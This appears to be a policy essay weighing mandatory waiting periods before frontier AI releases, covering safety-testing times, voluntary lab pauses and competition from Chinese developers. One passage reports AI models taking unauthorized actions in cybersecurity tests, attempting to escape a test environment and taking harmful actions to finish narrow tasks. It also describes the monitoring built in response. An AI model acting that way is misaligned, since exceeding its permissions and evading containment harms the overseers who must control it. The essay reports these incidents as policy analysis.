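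But a company can't pay more than it has. If the newcomer can lose only its $1.8 billion, it has reason to stop testing once another day would lower the chance of harm by less than about 0.28 percentage points. Even Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, could not pay for a disaster costing several trillion dollars. Liability is therefore least effective against the largest disasters, especially for the small companies that proponents of the capture argument want to protect. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the shortfall, but it would bring back a fixed cost that large companies can bear more easily.

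In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei rejects the view that liability is enough by itself and asks for regulation "in addition to" existing product liability rules. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not sufficient, because the incentives don't line up. Sacks's complaint about a process that replaces liability therefore does not apply to Amodei's November proposal, in which he says that AI regulation should not weaken liability at all.

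The two men may also mean different things by the word. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. Constantin reports that the European Union will go further from 9 December 2026, when it will apply strict liability to standalone software, so that an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. The difference matters for a waiting period because a company sued for carelessness could argue that it had waited as long as the law required. Under Amodei's proposal, that argument would not settle the case. A company that spent its 60 days on marketing and then released a model like Heron could still have to pay the hospitals, even though it had obeyed the waiting rule.

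## Whether competition shortens testing and whether delays are used to test

The case for an equal delay rests on the assumptions that competition makes companies test less and that they would use extra time for testing. Most of the evidence that competition has shortened testing comes from OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. The evidence on how companies use extra time comes from voluntary delays by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and both companies spent much of that time securing their own computer systems.

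### Testing times at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a person familiar with the tests who recalled that dangerous capabilities were discovered two months in. A 30-day wait would have ended well before then, and a 60-day wait at about the same time.

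GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first big trial of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for evaluating catastrophic risks from its models. Testers finished those evaluations in one week, the Washington Post reported in July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. William Saunders, a research engineer who left the company that February, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

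OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners". A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the schedule was tight and that the company should not do it that way again. If the tests had turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan would have prevented the release of a model with alarming results, but it also shows how committed the company was to its launch date.

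GPT-4o received more than a week of testing overall. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes over 100 outside testers who worked with successive snapshots of the model from early March until late June 2024, starting about two months before the launch and continuing after it. The Post's week covers only the evaluations for catastrophic risk, so a critic and a company can correctly quote very different testing times for the same model.

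In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats that testers had less than a week in some cases, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should be growing more careful as its models improved. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Many other outlets repeated the story without adding new sources, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

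The report's sources did speak directly about motive, saying that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. METR, the one named witness, said it had "relatively little time" with OpenAI's o3 model, and TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* adds that it had longer with o1, the previous flagship.

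Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Greater efficiency may well explain part of the change, but it explains less well why OpenAI seems to have left some tests out. Testers can find out how much a determined attacker could get from a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on specialised material such as biological data. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result only for the older GPT-4o.

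Days after the story appeared, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. The old version had ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, objected that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, while some experts praised its clearer risk categories. OpenAI had promised in July 2024 to allow more time for future tests. If the Financial Times's sources are right, it had broken that promise within about nine months.

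### Missing documents and rules that depend on rivals

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and tests. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) points out that Google had promised to publish such information, and that without it the public cannot know whether the company tested the model before launch. Because a company can run its tests and write them up later, the case is weak evidence about testing time, but it is better evidence that a company will launch before finishing its safety paperwork.

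Ayobami also cites Microsoft's launch of an AI search engine in February 2023, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Soon afterwards, the company's chatbot threatened some users. Longer testing might have exposed that behaviour, but the episode doesn't show how long Microsoft tested or whether it would have tested longer without a rival.

Companies' written policies are more revealing, because some allow a company to lower its standards in response to a rival's conduct. In the version of its safety policy that Ayobami examined, Anthropic reserved the right to reduce its required safeguards if another developer reached or approached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that several of the 12 companies it studied measure risk relative to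 competitors. It warns that this could let standards fall across the industry, since each company can cite the others as justification. It also found that most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

These clauses show that companies expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top" but calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The clauses do not show how many days of testing anyone has lost, and Stelling and colleagues caution that what a company does may differ from its written commitments.

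### Testing times and release pace in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI spent weeks testing Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, respectively, before partners received them, so test times have not simply kept falling after their earlier drop from six months to a few days.

GPT-6 Astra is a more telling case, because OpenAI added tests while under commercial pressure. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, meaning that the model might be able to plan and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It said it would test the model further before any release and slow its development until the right safeguards were ready (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra launched in September, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described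 the launch on the 11th. OpenAI therefore had between 25 and 35 days for more testing after its warning, in addition to the earlier tests that had prompted it.

Astra does not fit the claim that competition always shortens testing. It is harder to judge whether a month was enough. On 18 August, at most 24 days before the launch, OpenAI reported that many of its internal computing jobs involving Astra were still on hold because they did not meet its new security requirements.

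| Model | Release | Time | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Six months | Safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | Evaluations for catastrophic risk | Washington Post; OpenAI agreed |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About two months before launch | Probing of successive snapshots by outsiders | OpenAI |
| o3 | 2025 | Days | Access for some testers | Financial Times |
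| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to partners | 42 days | First internal use to partner access | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 25 to 35 days | Warning about cyber capabilities to launch | Dates in Axios and Siddiqui |

These figures do not establish a trend, because hardly any two of them measure the same thing. OpenAI's six months for GPT-4 included work to improve the model, while the days for o3 are how long individual testers had it. Individual testers might have had GPT-4 for well under six months.

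The outside testers who told Axios that their time had shrunk from weeks to days have a clearer complaint, but the kind of access evaluators get is also changing. OpenAI says that it has let independent laboratories evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has gone further, bringing evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture into the company with "employee-like access". An evaluator who works with a model throughout its development loses much less from a short gap before launch than one who first sees it in the final week, so the number of days between the end of training and the launch is no longer a good measure of that evaluator's testing time.

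Releases have become very frequent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is roughly one every two weeks, but it doesn't show how long Google tests each model, because testing periods can overlap. A developer that launches a model every two weeks and tests each for six has three in testing at any time. This pace reduces the testing each model gets only if the developer has too few testers for all three. If it has enough for only one, each model gets either two weeks of their full attention or six weeks of a third of it.

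AI is likely to leave even less time for testing, because it helps developers improve their models faster. According to The Straits Times, METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If tests that depend on people don't also speed up, testers will have about half as long to test each gain in ability.

### Other reasons for short tests

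Automation, small updates and a shortage of testers could all shorten tests even if a company had no rivals. A mandatory wait would do little good in these cases, so it matters how much of the shortening each one explains.

OpenAI attributed its shorter testing to automation, which is plausible. When it tested GPT-4, it was still inventing many of the tests, whereas a later team could run an existing set on every new snapshot. But OpenAI also reportedly stopped fine-tuning its newest models for dangerous tasks, which suggests that it ran fewer tests as well. Automation also cannot explain why METR had less time with o3 than with o1, because OpenAI's efficiency does not speed up METR's work by the same amount.

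If a new model differs only slightly from one that testers have already studied, much of the old evidence still applies. OpenAI made a similar argument when a former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one tested. The company answered that the snapshots it had tested were nearly identical to the finished model. The argument is reasonable for minor updates, but it implies that a company should test longer after a large advance. OpenAI did expand its tests for Astra, but it seems to have reduced them for o3, which the Financial Times's sources described as part of a line of increasingly powerful and potentially dangerous models.

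OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o because of the launch date, not because it lacked testers, although a shortage of testers is a problem across the industry. Its preparedness team rehearsed the tests for weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could begin as soon as the model arrived. A later launch would have given them more time with it.

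The launch date may still have had nothing to do with a rival. Even a company with no competitors would set deadlines to satisfy investors, reserve computing power or coordinate staff. The Post's sources complained about a date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen, whereas the Financial Times's sources named the competitors. Together, the two reports are fairly strong evidence that competition shortened some tests at OpenAI in 2025, and weaker evidence that it did so in 2024. They give no reason to assume that every developer behaves the same way.

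### How OpenAI and Anthropic used their own delays

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that during the pause, staff attacked the company's own research systems to find weaknesses, separated risky computing jobs from the internet, and extended monitoring to training runs and tests it had not covered before. Software now monitors a model's internal activity as it works, and staff who receive an alert are expected to pause the model unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

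This work was useful and addressed the kind of failure that had just happened. Most of it made the laboratory safer but did not measure how dangerous the next model was, so it was not the testing that supporters of a waiting period have in mind. OpenAI did more testing during a longer delay. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no end date, and used smaller runs to examine how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

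OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so a job running on 1,000 chips needs roughly 200 more for monitoring. A company that built such a system during a mandatory wait would still need that extra computing power after the wait ended.

Anthropic also paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after its models had acted without permission in cybersecurity tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models being too willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Nolan (2026) reports in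 *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool to block attempts to escape a test. Adler, by then at the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed both companies' pauses but thought they still lacked the "serious preventative controls" they should have used the time to put in place.

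No incident prompted the six-week postponement that Amodei announced on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security around its model weights and the quality of its alignment. The model was still far from public release because its pretraining had not begun, although Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a release.

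*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. Anthropic also says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If all of those date from November, it fixed at least 600 a day, which suggests that automated tools did much of the work and that many of the issues were small. The total is hard to interpret because an outdated password and an open route to the model weights would each count as one issue. The staff transfer is better evidence that the company took the delay seriously, because those people would otherwise have been building more capable models.

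Anthropic has also held back finished models. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei mentions one whose full internal use the company delayed "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls". This delay comes closest to what supporters hope a waiting period would achieve, which is that people test a new model while its use is restricted. Anthropic has given less detail about this delay than about its others.

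Some observers doubt that the companies give anything up by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have been busy with post-training during those weeks anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause, given how publicly Amodei had announced it. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes similar suspicions about OpenAI. Critics feared that laboratories would learn to present a disappointing training run as a safety pause, and that outsiders would find it very difficult to tell the two apart.

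OpenAI did pause at an awkward moment. 刘 reports that its investors were disappointed with its growth, since its revenue had risen only 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company still expected to launch its next model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. A long test before launch can require a company to give up its place in the release race, but OpenAI's pause did not immediately require this.

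Both companies slowed at around the same time, after similar embarrassments, so each had less reason to fear that the other would pull ahead. Siddiqui reports that in September Altman discussed a further voluntary pause and wanted rival laboratories to join it. This fits the argument that companies accept a delay more easily when their rivals face the same one, although the earlier pauses show that companies will sometimes pause briefly without a law.

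### From a chosen delay to a compulsory one

Voluntary delays probably give too favourable a picture of how companies would use compulsory ones. OpenAI paused because it had urgent repairs to make, but a law would also delay companies that had found no problem and planned no further tests. Companies are also more likely to announce a delay if they can describe what they achieved in it, so the public rarely hears about delays that went unused.

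Anthropic could move its pretraining staff to other work because it had postponed pretraining. A wait before public launch would free only the staff preparing the launch, since the pretraining staff could go on to train the next model. Under Amodei's proposed wait before research use, researchers could carry on with the previous model. Neither rule would free as many people for safety work as Anthropic's own delay did, unless a company chose to reassign staff.

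Voluntary delays can also last as long as the work requires, whereas a fixed wait would end on schedule even if the work was unfinished. Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining again if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and OpenAI's largest run was to stay on hold until the company had better evidence of alignment.

Companies might use a compulsory wait better than a voluntary one. A company that delays alone may stop waiting as soon as it has dealt with the most obvious danger, whereas a delay that also applied to its rivals would leave it time for slower tests, such as trials with biologists. The delays of 2026 cannot confirm this, because none of them required a company's rivals to wait too. The releases that companies held back at the US government's request are a closer comparison.

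In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain", which suggests he does not think delay leads to testing by itself. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests and sometimes does not. A legislator who agrees would want to attach duties to the waiting period, such as running a list of required tests or guaranteeing access for outsiders.

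### Records that could settle the question

With better records, researchers could separate the effect of competition from the other explanations. For each release, they would need the date the model's weights last changed, the company's planned launch date at that point, and the actual launch date. They would also need to know when each outside tester received the model, which version they received, and which tests the company planned, completed and dropped.

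They could then compare releases that came shortly before or after a rival's with other releases. Suppose the final tests averaged 20 days when a rival was about to launch and 32 days otherwise. If the 12-day gap remained among models with similar gains in ability, small updates could not explain it. If companies had also dropped tests in the shorter periods, automation would not explain it either. If testers had been ready and the company had ended their work to meet a launch date, a shortage of testers would be an unlikely cause. Even then, the comparison would need many releases from several companies, because developers tend to watch one another and their launches are not independent.

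To learn whether companies use added time to test, researchers would need delays that a company neither chose nor expected. A company that had planned 14 days of tests and then had to hold a model for 45 days might test on 40 of them, or might finish after 14 and leave the model alone until launch. Daily records of staff hours and computing power spent on tests would show which it did. Records of flaws found after day 14, and of whether the company repaired them before launch, would show whether the extra tests had made the model safer.

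Developers must already have most of this information, since they use it to schedule their staff and computers. They could publish the dates in their system cards without revealing how a model works, and evaluators who already have employee-like access could check them.

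## Whether developers abroad would gain

An American waiting period would bind only developers within reach of American law, and their rivals elsewhere could keep launching. President Donald Trump rejected a much milder measure for this reason on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

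### What foreign rivals could gain

If the best American model is still in its waiting period, a business that needs a model immediately may choose a Chinese one and keep using it after the American model is released. The Chinese developer can then spend the revenue on chips and researchers for its next model.

A small shift in customer spending could matter a great deal to a Chinese company. Z.ai, one of the best known, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of its GLM-5.2 model. If 1% of the roughly $10.7 billion that Anthropic would take in during a 60-day wait went to Z.ai instead, Z.ai would receive slightly more than its revenue for all of 2025.

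China also has many developers who could take the opportunity. Gul writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) that three American companies compete at the frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. Xiaomi, a consumer electronics maker, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in the top three on OpenRouter by the end of the month. Washington could not restrain so many companies by pressing one or two of them to hold back.

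Developers abroad could gain influence as well as money. According to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, American laboratories have concentrated on the largest models, while China has organised itself around open development and rapid deployment. A foreign government that runs its services on Chinese models comes to depend on Chinese suppliers. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that if the US government oversteps in its dealings with the laboratories, it will slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less. A fixed wait should harm that trust less than a sudden order like the one against Fable 5, because foreign customers could plan for the wait.

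The shift could even make the public less safe. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping when British and American government testers asked it to attack software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If a waiting period kept a well-guarded American model off the market for two months, some of its customers might switch to a model like Kimi K3, which nobody can withdraw.

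People who expect a winner-takes-all race between countries think even a few weeks could matter. In Tan's model, the country that deploys artificial general intelligence second gets almost nothing and loses its sovereignty. Anyone who accepts that assumption will object to a delay that has even a small chance of changing which country deploys first.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by how much earlier an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

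Kimi K3 made the gap look much smaller. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) in which it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results that Moonshot itself had published. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. It came out only 37 days after Fable 5.

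A developer chooses which benchmarks to publish, so those counts probably overstate Kimi K3's capabilities. A government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the model significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model but contrasted the assessment's finding with Moonshot's claim that it matches the best American models.

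By October the gap was back to about six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April, according to StanislavKrym's reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. That is a gap of 183 days. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, also put the lead at about six months that October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang estimates six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

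Some measures suggest the gap is narrowing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, though it compares models by access, not by country. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

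Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. Even a gap this small is compatible with a lag of several months. If the best score rises by half a percent a month, a developer that is 3% behind is six months behind.

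All these estimates compare publicly available models. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the company released a model of that class to everyone, so the American lead may be longer when unreleased models are counted. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, as the security specialist Carlos Perez points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*.

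### What a wait would subtract

Suppose a Chinese model launches G days after an American model of equal ability. If a law delays every American launch by D days and Chinese launch dates don't change, the American lead in public availability falls to G − D days.

| Gap without a wait (G) | Lead with a 30-day wait | Lead with a 60-day wait | Lead with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 210 days | 180 days | 150 days |
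| 180 days | 150 days | 120 days | 90 days |
| 120 days | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| 37 days | 7 days | 23 days behind | 53 days behind |

The order reverses only if D exceeds G. With a gap near 180 days, none of the waits in the table comes close to reversing it. If Kimi K3 had really been Fable 5's equal (the last row), a 30-day wait would have left the United States a week ahead, and a 60-day wait would have put it behind.

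The formula overstates the loss if American developers would have spent part of the time testing anyway. If a 60-day wait added only 18 days, as it would have for Mythos Preview's release to partners, a lead of 180 days would fall to 162.

A wait before launch shortens American developers' lead once, by the length of the wait, because it doesn't slow work on the next model. Amodei's proposed wait before research use could shorten the lead by more. If a 60-day wait set American developers back by the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, and Chinese developers kept their pace, a lead of 180 days would shrink to 54. The objection that developers abroad would gain is therefore more serious for Amodei's proposal than for a launch rule of the same length.

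A lead can also shrink enough to matter without disappearing. Suppose American companies finish a better model every 120 days and Chinese companies match each one 180 days after it is finished. Without a wait, each new American model goes on sale 60 days before Chinese companies match the previous one, so the best public model is always American. With a 90-day wait, Chinese companies match the first model on day 180, but the second American model doesn't launch until day 210. For 30 days in every 120, the best public models from the two countries are equally good, and a customer may well choose the cheaper one. A 30-day wait would create no such overlap.

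Many customers don't buy the best model. Xiaomi and Meituan won their share of OpenRouter while Chinese models were months behind, which suggests that these users care more about price and open weights than about having the best model. A one-month delay is therefore less likely to drive many more of them away. Companies that need the strongest model for difficult work could still use the previous American one, which is better than any Chinese model in the 180-day example with a 30-day wait.

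The Cipher Brief article reaches a similar conclusion about military power, calling a lead of three to six months effectively meaningless on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That is a good reason not to worry about a 30-day wait, unless AI itself speeds up adoption or one side gains a decisive advantage as soon as it has the model, as Tan assumes. Abu Baker thinks that the United States could slow down by a month without risking its lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore start waiting without an international agreement. The numbers support this for one month, but a 90-day wait would be much riskier if the lead is four months and still narrowing.

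### Covering foreign models sold at home

Congress could apply the wait to any frontier model sold in the United States, as Hassabis would do with his testing framework. Moonshot would then have to wait as long as OpenAI to sell to American customers, and the wait would not shrink American developers' lead at home.

This reply does not cover open weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Under a 60-day rule counted from the launch, the company could not have sold the model to Americans until 14 September, but anyone could have downloaded it seven weeks earlier. Congress could forbid large American cloud companies to host the model during the wait. That would keep it from customers who don't have their own chips, but Congress could do little about private copies.

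The rule would also let customers in other countries buy from Chinese developers immediately. Those customers account for much of the business that OpenAI and Anthropic could lose, since neither company offers its models in mainland China and both have few customers there.

### Rivals that learn from American models

Subtracting D from G assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American launches came later. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that policymakers should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those developers get from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation. A developer that distills a released American model trains on its outputs, so it can't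 begin until it can use that model.

Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by G days, and a mandatory wait delays American releases by D days. If a fraction k of that delay passes on to Chinese developers, their models arrive kD days later than they otherwise would, and the American lead becomes G − (1 − k)D days. With an initial lead of 180 days and a 60-day wait, the lead falls to 120 days if k is zero and 150 if k is one half. It stays at 180 if k is one, which is the case when Chinese developers depend entirely on the new American model.

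Nobody knows the value of k. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters) cited an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the question, since American officials want support for a crackdown and people close to the Chinese companies have reason to stress the companies' own work.

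Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and criticises the American campaign against it. Whether the practice is legitimate doesn't change the effect of a delay, because a developer has to wait for the American model before distilling it.

Kimi K3 offers some evidence that k is between zero and one. In *America First*, mtslive is sure that the model borrows something from American models, but also credits Chinese laboratories with techniques that American ones have since adopted. mtslive thinks that slowing American models would plausibly slow open models elsewhere. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than its other scores imply. A likely reason is that American companies block most requests for help with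 cyberattacks, so a rival can't collect many good examples to train on. If so, a wait would slow Chinese developers more in some skills than in others.

The reply works best for a wait before public launch. Trusted partners would have the model in the meantime, but a company can watch a few dozen partners much more closely than millions of customers. Such a wait would not prevent theft, though. Amodei's wait before research use wouldn't delay the launch, so Chinese developers could start distilling the new model immediately. They might even be able to use it in their research before its American developer could.

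A successful crackdown on distillation would change both k and G. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction Chinese companies that illicitly train on the outputs of American models, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, and Fudan University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint system to counter it. If these measures work, k would fall and a wait would delay Chinese developers less, but G should grow because those developers would lose a source of progress. The United States could then accept a longer wait, even though its rivals would share less of the delay.

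### China's own rules before release

Chinese developers already face limits on when they can launch. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Regulators review these services before launch, largely to control political content, so in practice the requirement is closer to an approval rule than to a fixed waiting period.

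The measures set no deadline for the whole review. For the algorithm filing, they refer to an earlier regulation that gives officials 30 working days, or about six weeks, once the papers are complete, but the full review can take longer. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, more than five months later. That case is a poor guide to 2026, because the rules took effect only two weeks before the opening and Baidu may have had other reasons to wait. More recently, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and its successor 99 days apart, so the rules permit frequent launches.

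Epoch AI and CAISI compare release dates, so G already includes any time that a Chinese model spends with regulators, and treating the Chinese review as extra protection for the American lead would count that time twice. The review would help to offset a new American wait only if China lengthened the review. The measures also apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer is free to serve foreign customers first.

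In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology already public through open-source releases. Foreigners mainly use Chinese models in these ways. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), but this would hardly affect a company that offers its model through a website.

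### The chips to serve new customers

A Chinese developer also needs enough computing power to serve its customers. Moonshot recently had to suspend new subscriptions because it had too little, according to the UDLAP summary. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," the technology consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent, referring to Chinese developers' supply of chips. A company short of chips can't take on many American customers during a 60-day wait, however good its model is. The shortage limits the spread of open weights much less, because other companies can run them on their own chips.

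In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers computing power the real American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack regards this as a lead of several years, compared with a lead of a few months in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that speed, an American laboratory that lost ground equal to 60 days of Chinese progress would need about 67 days to regain it.

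If American laboratories worked nearly twice as fast, as estimated, their lead should have widened, but it has stayed near six or seven months and may have narrowed. Distillation probably explains part of this, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with little computing power try to use it more efficiently. Since greater speed has not widened the lead so far, it might not quickly restore the lead after a waiting period.

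Parrack also has a different policy in mind, in which companies slow their research but keep deploying their models. The United States could then use its nine-to-one advantage to serve customers and the military. This policy fits Amodei's wait before research use better than a wait before public launch, which would keep the newest model out of use.

Parrack adds that a waiting period may delay American laboratories by less than its full length, since OpenAI's safety failures have already set it back weeks to months through forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a 30-day wait prevented one such setback a year, it could make up for much of the delay it caused. Time spent securing the laboratories would also protect the American lead, because China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights.

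### Ways to reduce the loss

Allied countries could adopt the same waiting period. If the European Union, Britain and Japan also applied it to every frontier model sold there, a Chinese developer would have to wait in most rich markets, and American companies would be at a disadvantage only in the countries that didn't adopt it. The waiting period would have to start from the same event everywhere, or a model might be released in London a month before New York. In his September essay, Amodei asked democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, but neither allies nor Congress can solve the problem of open weights.

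An agreement with China would address the objection directly, since both countries' developers would wait. But an equal delay favours whoever is ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if it refuses. Such a threat could make a deal look better to China than refusing, but it could also persuade China that the United States wants to win the race rather than slow it.

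Each country could easily see the other's launches, but checking that the other waits before research use would require data centre inspections. Tan expects verification to slow a race during development but to become unstable near the end, when a country that breaks the agreement could win everything before the other reacts. The two governments have taken a much smaller step so far. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed.

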